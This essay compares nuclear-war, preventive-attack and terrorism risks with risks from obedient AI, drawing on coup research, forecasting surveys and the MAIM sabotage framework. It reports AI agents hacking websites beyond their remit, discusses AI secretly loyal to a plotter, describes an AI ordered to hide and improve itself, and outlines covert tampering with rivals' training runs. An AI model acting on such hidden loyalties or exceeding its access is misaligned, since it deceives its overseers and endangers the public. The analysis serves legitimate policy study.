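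The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also wanted to threaten the Soviet Union. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation with authority over international security and press Moscow to join. If Moscow still refused after time to consider, he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell meant the threat to prevent war and was not calling for an immediate attack. Russell thought the threat could work only until the arms race was under way. One audience member, however, remembered him saying that the only way to avoid a far worse war later was for America to launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

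Blitz is probably right about what Russell wanted. But an ultimatum is only peaceful if the other side is likely to accept it, and Blitz writes that Russell thought a negotiated agreement was unlikely. Given what historians now believe about Stalin, Russell's policy would probably have led to either war or an empty threat.

### Why the United States did not attack

The shortage of bombs is almost enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947. Thirteen bombs would have covered less than a fifth of the target areas in the 1949 plan. Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered, and American planners knew too little about the country to choose targets well. The shortage had ended by the mid-1950s, when the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union. It still had not attacked, but by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear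 weapons.

The Soviet army was a problem for America throughout its atomic monopoly. After demobilisation it still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had roughly 775,000 soldiers on the continent. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American planners expected a war to leave much of Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year and to kill hundreds of thousands of people on the allied side, perhaps millions. In a lecture in Amsterdam in October 1947, reported by the news agency N.Z.P.A., Russell predicted that in a war fought after Russia had atomic bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western part of the continent and America would bomb it. The threat of occupation was just as real before Russia tested its first bomb in 1949. Western Europe was in effect a hostage, and the Harmon committee had found that atomic bombing would not free it quickly.

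Public opinion also restrained Truman, because Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. But support for a preventive war grew noticeably after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had the bomb. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for one, noting that American superiority in atomic weapons "will never be greater than at present". Truman still did not attack, so public reluctance was not the only thing holding him back.

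There is some evidence of moral restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Wallace wrote in his diary that the president found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. Some officials also thought that starting a war was contrary to American principles. It is hard to say how much such scruples would have counted if an attack had looked cheap. In 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, the idea briefly tempted a president again. (Zaidi and Dafoe name Truman, but Eisenhower was in office by then.)

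Many officials also felt no urgency. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956, and some officials opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests. When aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, some senior people refused to believe it had happened, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. Better intelligence might therefore have made war more likely by showing how soon the monopoly would end.

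The expected damage from a general war seems the strongest of these explanations, since it applied both before and after 1949 and would have deterred even a leader without scruples. Later cases support it. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but held back both times. China was huge, and North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. Governments did attack countries that could do less damage in return.

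### Attacks to keep others from the bomb

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Iraq then put more effort into a secret programme to enrich uranium, so the attack may have sped up the weapons programme it was meant to stop, though historians still argue about this. Israel also bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.

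The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a much larger war. President Bush and his officials told the public that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme, and Bush warned against waiting for a "smoking gun" that could come as a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. As with the missile gap, a government had acted on a mistaken belief about another country's weapons, this time by going to war. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed.

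Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025, saying Iran was close to being able to make a bomb. Iran, which had enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need, denied that it wanted one. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. By then about a thousand people had died in Iran, according to its government, and Iranian missiles had killed around thirty in Israel. Afterwards international inspectors could not establish where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, with aims well beyond the nuclear programme.

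None of these attacks was a deliberate war as defined here, because nobody used a nuclear weapon. But governments carried them out mainly to stop another state from getting the bomb, or gave that as their main public reason. Without nuclear weapons, Israel would have had no reason to bomb Osirak. American leaders also had other motives for invading Iraq in 2003, so not every death there can be blamed on nuclear technology. Even if only a small share of those deaths counts, rivalry between states over nuclear weapons has killed far more people since 1945 than nuclear terrorism, which has killed nobody, or the crashes of nuclear-armed aircraft. It therefore belongs with war and arms racing in the ranking, although a list limited to nuclear explosions would leave it out. The equivalent for AI would be sabotaging or attacking a rival's AI projects.

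### Ruling citizens with a bomb

Under a rule that began with Truman's order of August 1945, the US president alone can order a nuclear attack, without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary. Officers check that the order comes from the president, and no crew member can launch a missile alone. Officers may refuse a clearly illegal order, but nobody in the chain of command has the job of judging whether an order is wise. In 1974, in the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order, although he had no legal power to block one.

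This gives one person extraordinary power to destroy but little power to govern. A ruler needs people to pay taxes, work and obey the law, and needs to find and stop those who organise against him. A bomb can do none of this. Using it on a rebellious city would kill the ruler's supporters along with his opponents and ruin the place he wanted to control, so few people would believe a threat to use it.

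In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and took control of the briefcase used to authorise nuclear attacks. They had access to the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but they needed soldiers to clear the crowds around the Russian parliament, and an elite unit refused to storm the building. The coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

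### Obedient AI and the people who refuse

Filan (2025) begins *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the researcher, by asking how people stage coups without AI. Plotters always need some soldiers to seize buildings, others to stay in their barracks, and officials to keep the government running afterwards. Many of these people wait to see who is winning, so a few early refusals can ruin a plot.

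Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader could seize power without persuading many humans to help. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 50 people, each with a 95 per cent chance of going along, and any refusal is fatal. If they decide independently, the plot has about an 8 per cent chance of getting past them all. If obedient machines replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 77 per cent. (In reality people watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but replacing them would still help the plotters.)

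The report describes three routes to such a coup. A head of state or a company could make an institution's AI systems loyal only to its leader. Someone could secretly build AI systems that appeared to serve the public but were loyal to that person. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack computers. The second route conflicts with the definition of obedient AI used here, because a system with a secret loyalty would not report its actions truthfully. The other two are compatible with complete obedience. A head of government could use the first openly, by replacing officials who might object with obedient AI systems.

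A reader of the version posted to LessWrong, an online forum, objected that anyone attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few humans left to control it. This is a serious worry about real systems, but it doesn't apply if we assume the AI is obedient, so plotters would have one less strong reason to hesitate.

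The best objection is that obedience does not determine whom the AI obeys. Barak's law-following AI would refuse to help with a coup. If parliaments, courts, the armed forces and rival companies all had comparable systems, a plotter would have to overcome AI as well as people. Automating existing armies would also take years, which would leave time to notice the danger. Davidson and his co-authors largely accept this, and recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities. But some of the leaders these safeguards are meant to restrain would have to adopt them, and a sudden jump in capability could give one group a long lead before the safeguards were in place. The objection therefore shows how to reduce the risk, but it is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

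In eighty years, no ruler has kept power at home by means of nuclear weapons, but that reflects the limits of the weapons. It is therefore almost no evidence of how often obedient AI would let a ruler do so. Ordinary coups are a better starting point for estimating that risk. Political scientists have counted almost 500 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Most took place in poor countries with weak institutions, and all of them depended on people who could have refused.

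## How sure can we be that state war outranks the other nuclear risks?

Governments have used nuclear weapons in only one war, in the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Apart from survivors of those attacks who later developed cancer, everyone nuclear weapons have killed since then died from something other than the weapons' use in war.

### Deaths so far

Most of these later victims probably died of cancer from test fallout. The nuclear powers exploded more than 500 weapons in the atmosphere, and winds carried the radioactive debris around the world. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that this fallout would cause 430,000 fatal cancers by the year 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. Nobody can identify the individual victims. The estimate assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses, and multiplies tiny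 doses by billions of people. If very small doses do no harm, the true number is much lower.

Making the weapons also killed people. More than 5,000 uranium miners in East Germany, whose ore went to the Soviet bomb programme, developed lung cancer that the authorities blamed on their work. In the autumn of 1957, a fire in a British plutonium reactor at Windscale may have caused about a hundred cancer deaths. That autumn a waste tank also exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes. Estimates of how many of them died as a result vary widely.

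| Cause | Deaths so far |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Japan | 110,000 to 210,000 by the end of 1945 |
| Fallout from tests | Perhaps 430,000 by 2000, possibly far fewer |
| Mining and production | Thousands |
| Crashes and fires involving weapons | 12 in the four accidents described earlier |
| Accidental detonation | 0 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0 |

Governments tested weapons because they were competing with each other, so the fallout deaths belong under rivalry between states, as do the raids on reactors. Counted this way, state rivalry has caused nearly all the deaths. This supports the ranking less than it seems to, because Japan had no nuclear weapons, and the attacks of 1945 show what one bomb does to a city but very little about a war between two nuclear powers. Nobody has died from such a war, from nuclear terrorism or from accidental detonation. The ranking therefore depends mostly on events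 that have not happened, and on people's estimates of how likely and how bad they would be.

### How many people a war would kill

When American planners estimated in 1961 that their own attack would kill 325 million people, they left out its effects on the climate. As *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out, nobody realised that nuclear weapons could cause a "nuclear winter" until about four decades after their invention. Scientists worked out the mechanism in the early 1980s. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise with that air into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so the soot would stay up for years and spread around the world, making the ground below darker and colder.

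The best-known recent estimate of the resulting famine comes from Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These are four of their scenarios:

| Weapons exploded over cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
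|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many of its own people as it can at a bare survival level. If countries shared food equally and people ate all the grain that now goes to livestock and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The scenario with 926 million people short of food is closer to India and Pakistan's present forces than the one with 2.5 billion, because they have about 360 warheads between them and most are probably well below 100 kilotons.

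Other scientists doubt that so much soot would get so high. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the disagreement back to the 1980s. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued then that even an unanswered attack could ruin the attacker by changing the climate, while Edward Teller, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, replied that too much was uncertain to know. University and civilian scientists still mostly find severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons mostly find little. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture has shaped their judgement. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that their findings are wrong,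 and he concedes that the uncertainties are real and that the first researchers were not politically neutral either.

Congress asked the National Academies to review the question, but their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle it. The committee found that uncertainty grows at each step from explosion to famine. For example, modern cities may burn differently from the cities of 1945, and nobody knows how rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, or the use of a whole arsenal when about half is more likely. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 behind the figure of 5 billion. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout, so the total harm could also be worse than the effects it reviewed. A United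 Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Researchers are still adding effects to the list, though the newest one is far smaller than the famine estimates. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculated how a nuclear war would change the number of deaths from skin cancer. A war between India and Pakistan would damage the ozone layer and cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century. A war between the United States and Russia would reduce skin cancer deaths by up to 17,000, because the soot would shade the ground.

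The dispute about soot matters less to the ranking than one might expect. Even if the sceptics are entirely right and nobody starves, direct deaths in these war scenarios run from 27 million to 360 million, far more than a single terrorist bomb would cause. A 2006 RAND Corporation study estimated about 60,000 early deaths from a 10-kiloton bomb in the port of Long Beach, and estimates for midtown Manhattan on a working day reach about half a million. The smallest war scenario above, set in very crowded cities, averages 270,000 direct deaths per bomb. A range of 100,000 to 500,000 deaths per terrorist bomb therefore seems reasonable. On these figures, war would kill at least fifty times as many people, so the ranking depends on whether it is also more than fifty times less likely.

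### The 2005 survey

In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), 67 of 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation (79 per cent) expected that if a nuclear attack happened within ten years, terrorists rather than a government would carry it out. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of any nuclear attack in the world in that period was 20 per cent, and their average estimate was 29 per cent.

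These answers don't contradict a ranking that puts war first, because Lugar asked which attack was more likely, not which would do more expected harm. Someone who thought a terrorist bomb was four times as likely as a war would still rank war far higher by expected deaths.

The survey is also a poor measure of likelihood. Lugar said it was not a scientific poll. He sent the questions to 132 people whose opinions he respected and left out serving officials. Those who replied included Graham Allison and Lugar's legislative partner Sam Nunn. Scouras objects that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so most of the experts had to be wrong, and that nobody recorded their reasoning. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later references to the survey, most of them uncritical. One news item announced a 70 per cent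 chance of nuclear terrorism, although Lugar's 70 per cent covered attacks with any weapon of mass destruction, including chemical weapons and "dirty bombs" that only scatter radioactive material. The journalist Carl Bialik was an exception. He argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate danger because it makes their expertise more valuable.

Another question in the survey gives Bialik some support. Lugar asked how many more countries would have a working nuclear weapon within ten years, and the median answer was four. The real number was at most one, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Only 8 of the 77 people who answered had expected fewer than two. The forecasts of attack are harder to score, since a 20 per cent risk leaves an 80 per cent chance that no attack happens. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year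 estimates to come true, and no nuclear attack happened that year.

### The 2024 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, the median superforecaster said 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public said 10 per cent. The typical expert or superforecaster spent about nine hours on the two questionnaires and explained their answers in writing, which addresses some of Scouras's complaints about the earlier survey.

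The answers still varied widely. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Participants rated a conflict between Russia and NATO as the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly over four others: China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran.

Williams and colleagues also asked about particular events that might happen before 2030 and how much each would change the forecast of a catastrophe. The figures are medians.

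| Event before 2030 | Chance, experts | Effect on their forecast | Chance, superforecasters | Effect on their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate detonation | 1.0% | × 4 | 0.5% | × 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | × 3 | 0.1% | × 3 |
| Accidental detonation | 1.0% | × 1 | 0.05% | × 1 |
| Non-state group acquires a weapon | 1% | × 2 | 0.3% | × 1.8 |

The experts thought the first three events were about equally likely but would have different consequences. A government that used a bomb, on purpose or because it thought it was under attack, would probably face retaliation, whereas an accident would typically leave the median forecast unchanged. About 15 per cent of participants would lower their forecast after an accident, some because it might shock governments into being more careful.

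Expert opinion about nuclear terrorism seems to have changed a lot since 2005. The median expert now gives a 1 per cent chance that any non-state group acquires a nuclear weapon by 2030, which it would have to do before using one, and a higher combined chance that a government detonates one in an attack or by mistake. Events between the two surveys may explain some of the change, since al-Qaeda lost most of its leaders, many countries gave up their weapons-usable material, and Russia invaded Ukraine. But the surveys also had different participants and questions, and experts may worry most about whatever has happened recently.

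Nobody yet knows how accurate such forecasts are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions that resolve within about six months. An earlier tournament they list shows how unreliable estimates of small probabilities can be. In 2022, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of about 1.8 per cent that nuclear weapons would cut the human population by at least a tenth, or some 800 million people, by 2050. The superforecasters of 2024 gave a lower chance to an event with about 10 million deaths. The 2022 forecast's end date was five years later, but that cannot account for the difference.

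### Comparing expected deaths

The 2024 forecasts count only catastrophes that kill at least 10 million people. A single terrorist bomb could not kill that many, so nearly all of the forecast risk must come from war. Multiplying the forecasts by 10 million deaths gives a minimum for the expected harm of war. For terrorism, it is fair to use the highest estimate discussed earlier, Allison's 51 per cent per decade. Over two decades, about the same period as the survey, that means a 76 per cent chance of at least one attack.

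| Danger over about two decades | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, median expert | 5% | at least 10 million | at least 500,000 |
| War, median superforecaster | 1% | at least 10 million | at least 100,000 |
| Terrorist bomb, Allison's rate | 76% | 100,000 | 76,000 |
| Terrorist bomb, Allison's rate | 76% | 500,000 | 380,000 |
| Terrorist bomb, 5% per decade | 10% | 500,000 | 49,000 |

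Under the experts' forecast, war ranks first even when compared with the worst case for terrorism. Under the superforecasters' forecast, the minimum for war is higher than the figure for terrorism if each bomb kills 100,000 people, but well below it if each kills 500,000.

The minimum is a very cautious figure for war, though. At a 1 per cent chance, war's expected deaths exceed Allison's 380,000 once its average toll passes 38 million, and direct deaths alone exceed 38 million in three of the four scenarios above. If the average toll were 360 million, the superforecasters' forecast would imply 3.6 million expected deaths.

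It is fairer to use one group's answers for both dangers than to compare some people's forecast of war with Allison's forecast of terrorism. If the 1 per cent chance of a non-state group acquiring a weapon by 2030 continued at the same rate, it would reach about 3.6 per cent by 2045. If every group that acquired a bomb used it and killed 500,000 people, the expected toll would be about 18,000, against at least 500,000 for war, which is 28 times as high. The superforecasters' answers give about 5,400 for terrorism and at least 100,000 for war, which is 18 times as high.

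Several changes in assumptions could still rank terrorism above state war. Allison's 76 per cent is the chance of at least one attack. If attacks continued at a constant rate, the expected number over two decades would be about 1.4. At 500,000 deaths each, that makes 713,000 expected deaths, more than both minimum figures for war. Governments would surely react to the first attack, though, so a constant rate is unlikely. A group with ten bombs would also change the result. Even at a 5 per cent chance of attack per decade, ten bombs killing 500,000 people each would mean about 490,000 expected deaths over two decades. Counting wars that terrorists provoked as terrorism would also move some of the largest death tolls out of the war category.

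Otherwise, war would have to be extremely improbable to rank below nuclear terrorism. If a war would kill 360 million people, its chance over two decades would have to be below about one in a thousand for terrorism to outrank it, even at Allison's highest estimate. If the chance of nuclear terrorism is 5 per cent per decade, which fits the record better, the chance of war would have to be below about one in 7,000.

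### Survivors and luck

Eighty years without a nuclear war between states is modest evidence that the chance is that low, but people can only look back over a record they have survived. Suppose 1,000 worlds like ours each had a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year. After eighty years, about 448 would have had no nuclear war. At an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, about 923 would have had none. A peaceful record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely at the lower risk.

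But if each war kills five in every eight people, the worlds that had a war contain fewer people to look back, so a randomly chosen person is more likely to live in a world that escaped war. Weighting the worlds by their survivors raises the chance of seeing a peaceful record to 68 per cent at the higher risk and 97 per cent at the lower. The record is then only 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher. If war killed everyone, all observers would see peace at either risk, and the record would be no evidence of which risk is right.

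Philosophers disagree about whether to weight worlds by their observers. Without the weighting, the factor stays at 2.1, which is still weak evidence. If the weighting is right, it affects war much more than terrorism, because a terrorist bomb would leave almost everyone alive. Twenty years without nuclear terrorism would then count almost fully against Allison's rate, while eighty years without nuclear war would count less against a high risk of war. The weighting therefore favours ranking war first.

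Close calls provide some evidence that the absence of war alone does not, but people interpret them very differently. According to Scouras, Kennedy thought during the Cuban missile crisis that the chance of the Soviets going to war was between one in three and even. His adviser McGeorge Bundy, looking back 26 years later, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. Neither knew that the B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Even a one in a hundred chance of killing the 325 million people in the American war plan amounts to more than 3 million expected deaths from a single crisis.

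The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that luck is part of the reason there has been no unwanted nuclear explosion. Leaders and scholars, he says, give too much credit to control, which in some cases had already failed. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, replies that prudent people and effective safeguards are enough to explain the record, and that the famous close calls were not very close. The B-59 incident shows how hard it is to choose between these views, because it offers evidence for both. The rule that several officers had to agree worked, as Tertrais would expect, but luck also played a part, since by most accounts Arkhipov was aboard only because he was the flotilla's chief of staff.

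Pelopidas and Tertrais can both be right, about different incidents. As discussed earlier, several more barriers stood between Petrov's alarm and war, and the Cuban crisis had fewer. If Pelopidas is right, war was more likely than its absence suggests, and it outranks terrorism by a wider margin. Tertrais's argument would narrow that margin, but to reverse the ranking he would have to show that safeguards held the risk of war below roughly one in a thousand over two decades, and the record is much too short for that.

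## What carries over from nuclear rivalry to AI that obeys its controllers?

War between states ranked first among nuclear dangers under four conditions. Governments owned the weapons, and each feared falling behind its rivals, which kept the rivalry dangerous. A government under attack could usually identify the attacker and could retaliate, which gave leaders a strong reason not to start a war. If obedient AI kept the rivalry but weakened this deterrent, war between states could be an even greater danger than it was with nuclear weapons alone.

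### Testing the conditions

Governments have a looser hold on AI than they had on the bomb. Private companies lead its development, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out. But the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, few companies can make those chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large datacentres. In a crisis a government could probably take control of the leading systems on its own territory. (Copies in other hands are a separate problem.)

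Fear of falling behind carries over easily. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads, and Germany's fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War even though Germany launched only 17 large warships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), policymakers think second place in AI would be much less safe. They tend to equate it with total defeat, partly because rivals might never catch up with a leader whose AI kept improving itself. In its National Security Strategy the Trump administration wrote that AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to lead the field. Policymakers may be wrong about second place because, as the Modern War Institute notes, technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or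 decades to spread. But the missile gap showed that a mistaken belief can be enough to speed up a race.

Radar and satellites can trace a ballistic missile to its launch site, but a cyberattack is much harder to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI may make tracing harder still, which would tempt attackers who expected to stay hidden. A government may also struggle to show that an accident was not an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. Obedient AI would cause fewer such accidents and would truthfully tell its own government what it had done, but the other government would still have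 to trust its rival's account.

A country can retaliate as long as its nuclear arsenal survives, and the threat of retaliation is the main restraint on war. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grids and communications with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still launch its missiles. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired, which would remove the threat of retaliation.

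The severity of war also carries over. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them over AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war over anything else. War between states could therefore remain a large danger even if AI did not make it any deadlier.

### Attacking before it is too late

A rival's progress could give a government a reason to attack even if nobody is malicious or mistaken. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the period when AI begins to automate research, attributes this to what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose two countries share something worth 100. If the weaker one attacks now, it can expect to get 20 and the stronger one 40, with the rest lost in the war. If it waits until the stronger country has superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), it expects to keep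 only 5. Both countries would prefer any peaceful deal that left the weaker one with between 20 and 60. But the weaker country attacks because it knows the stronger one would have no reason to honour such a deal once it had superintelligence.

During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union could at least expect to build its own bomb. A government that thought it could never catch up would be in a worse position.

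In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd extends the problem to many players. He supposes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and that it follows orders. His argument then runs:

1. The first owners of AGI could try to stop everyone else from building it, but this would mean sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the world. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, so they probably hold back.
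2. More groups get AGI, and each group's system can improve itself.
3. Eventually somebody orders their AI to hide, build robot factories, underground if necessary, and make itself more intelligent until it has a weapon that will work.
4. Whoever does this first probably wins, so waiting is dangerous for everyone.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the others do, and nobody can punish a betrayal in a later round.

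Whether attacking is better for every owner depends on what the owners want. Suppose that an attack always succeeds, that an owner who waits loses everything if someone else attacks, and that each owner values peace at 100. An owner who values ruling the world at 130 attacks at once. One who values it at 60, because of the deaths involved, attacks only if the chance that somebody else will attack is above 40 per cent. For one who values it at 10, the threshold is 90 per cent. Herd likewise argues, without numbers, that the worst owner tends to attack first while more ethical ones hold off. The risk also grows with the number of owners. If each has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving the order, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5 per cent with five owners and about 39 per cent with fifty. Herd thinks a handful of governments could survive this risk for a while,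 though not indefinitely.

A reader objected that Herd's argument contradicts itself. Herd says that stopping everyone else from building AGI, which he calls a "pivotal act", would be very difficult. The reader argued that if the first attack wins outright, it is a pivotal act, so a pivotal act can't be that difficult. A winner that couldn't stop others from building new AI would not stay ahead for long. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes, but replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous. Better owners may therefore put it off until it would be even bloodier, and the worst owner may act first.

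This reply saves the argument but changes the source of the danger. If attacking works, the leader can attack before anyone else has AGI, and Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI would probably try. One controller would then dominate the others or, if other governments saw this coming, they would go to war to prevent it.

Barak is more optimistic in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. He thinks the world can handle some AI systems that obey bad people if responsible people control the vast majority of computing power and work to give defenders the advantage. He and Herd therefore disagree about whether a small hidden system could outgrow a much larger number of law-abiding ones. No historical case can settle this because no weapon has ever improved itself.

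### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to act before a rival gets that far. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, either because it might lose control of its AI or because it might keep control and use the AI against them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. With obedient AI only the second reason remains, but it may become stronger, because a government seeking dominance would want a superintelligence that reliably followed orders.

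The process has several steps:

1. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building. At most companies, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, one previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on a project.
2. Governments make clear that they will disable any project they regard as a bid for dominance, and how they would escalate.
3. If the project continues, insiders tamper with its data or its trained parameters, or hackers quietly spoil the training. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the damage may look like bad luck.
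4. If that fails, the rival openly attacks the datacentre's cooling or power supply by computer, and might then use missiles.
5. In the worst case the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying a datacentre would offer little protection, because it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that the threat of sabotage alone may hold them back. To keep the stand-off stable, they recommend agreeing not to fortify datacentres, building them far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

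MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government threatens to attack first, while its rival is still developing its AI. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer precedent. As happened after Osirak, an attack might only drive the work into hiding, and a missile attack on an American or Chinese datacentre would be far riskier, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat of covert sabotage is much more credible, but sabotage that looks like an accident doesn't deter anyone unless the victim suspects it was deliberate.

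### Could rivals see superintelligence coming?

The threat works only if governments can tell when a rival is getting close, and the Modern War Institute doubts that they could. Nothing would reveal the first superintelligence as clearly as radioactive traces revealed the first Soviet atomic test. People might recognise it only gradually. American surprise at the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that governments can misjudge even ordinary advances. AI Frontiers adds that outsiders can estimate a rival's datacentre capacity but not how its AI would perform in battle.

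Inspections would help less than they did with missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers can partly examine a model's internal workings, but they have not produced results that the whole field would accept as proof.

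Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that rivals do not need to identify exactly when a project becomes dangerous, because a state can expect sabotage as soon as any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. Their argument also relies on espionage, on inspections that governments could demand under threat of sabotage, and on computing power as a guide to an AI's capabilities, because the two are closely linked and large datacentres are hard to hide. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that rivals would act too late, but it increases the risk that they would act by mistake.

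Suppose that one large AI project in 50 is a bid for dominance. Spies recognise 80 per cent of these bids but mistake 10 per cent of ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 16 of the 20 bids and wrongly accuse 98 harmless projects. About six in seven accusations would then be false, and a government that acted on every accusation would repeatedly attack a nuclear power over harmless projects. A higher standard of evidence would reduce these errors but miss more real bids.

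Obedient AI might help with this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect a rival's datacentre and report only whether the work complied with an agreement, without revealing secrets. But both governments would have to be sure that the AI obeyed the agreement and not whoever had built it, and a rival might be unable to verify this even if it were true.

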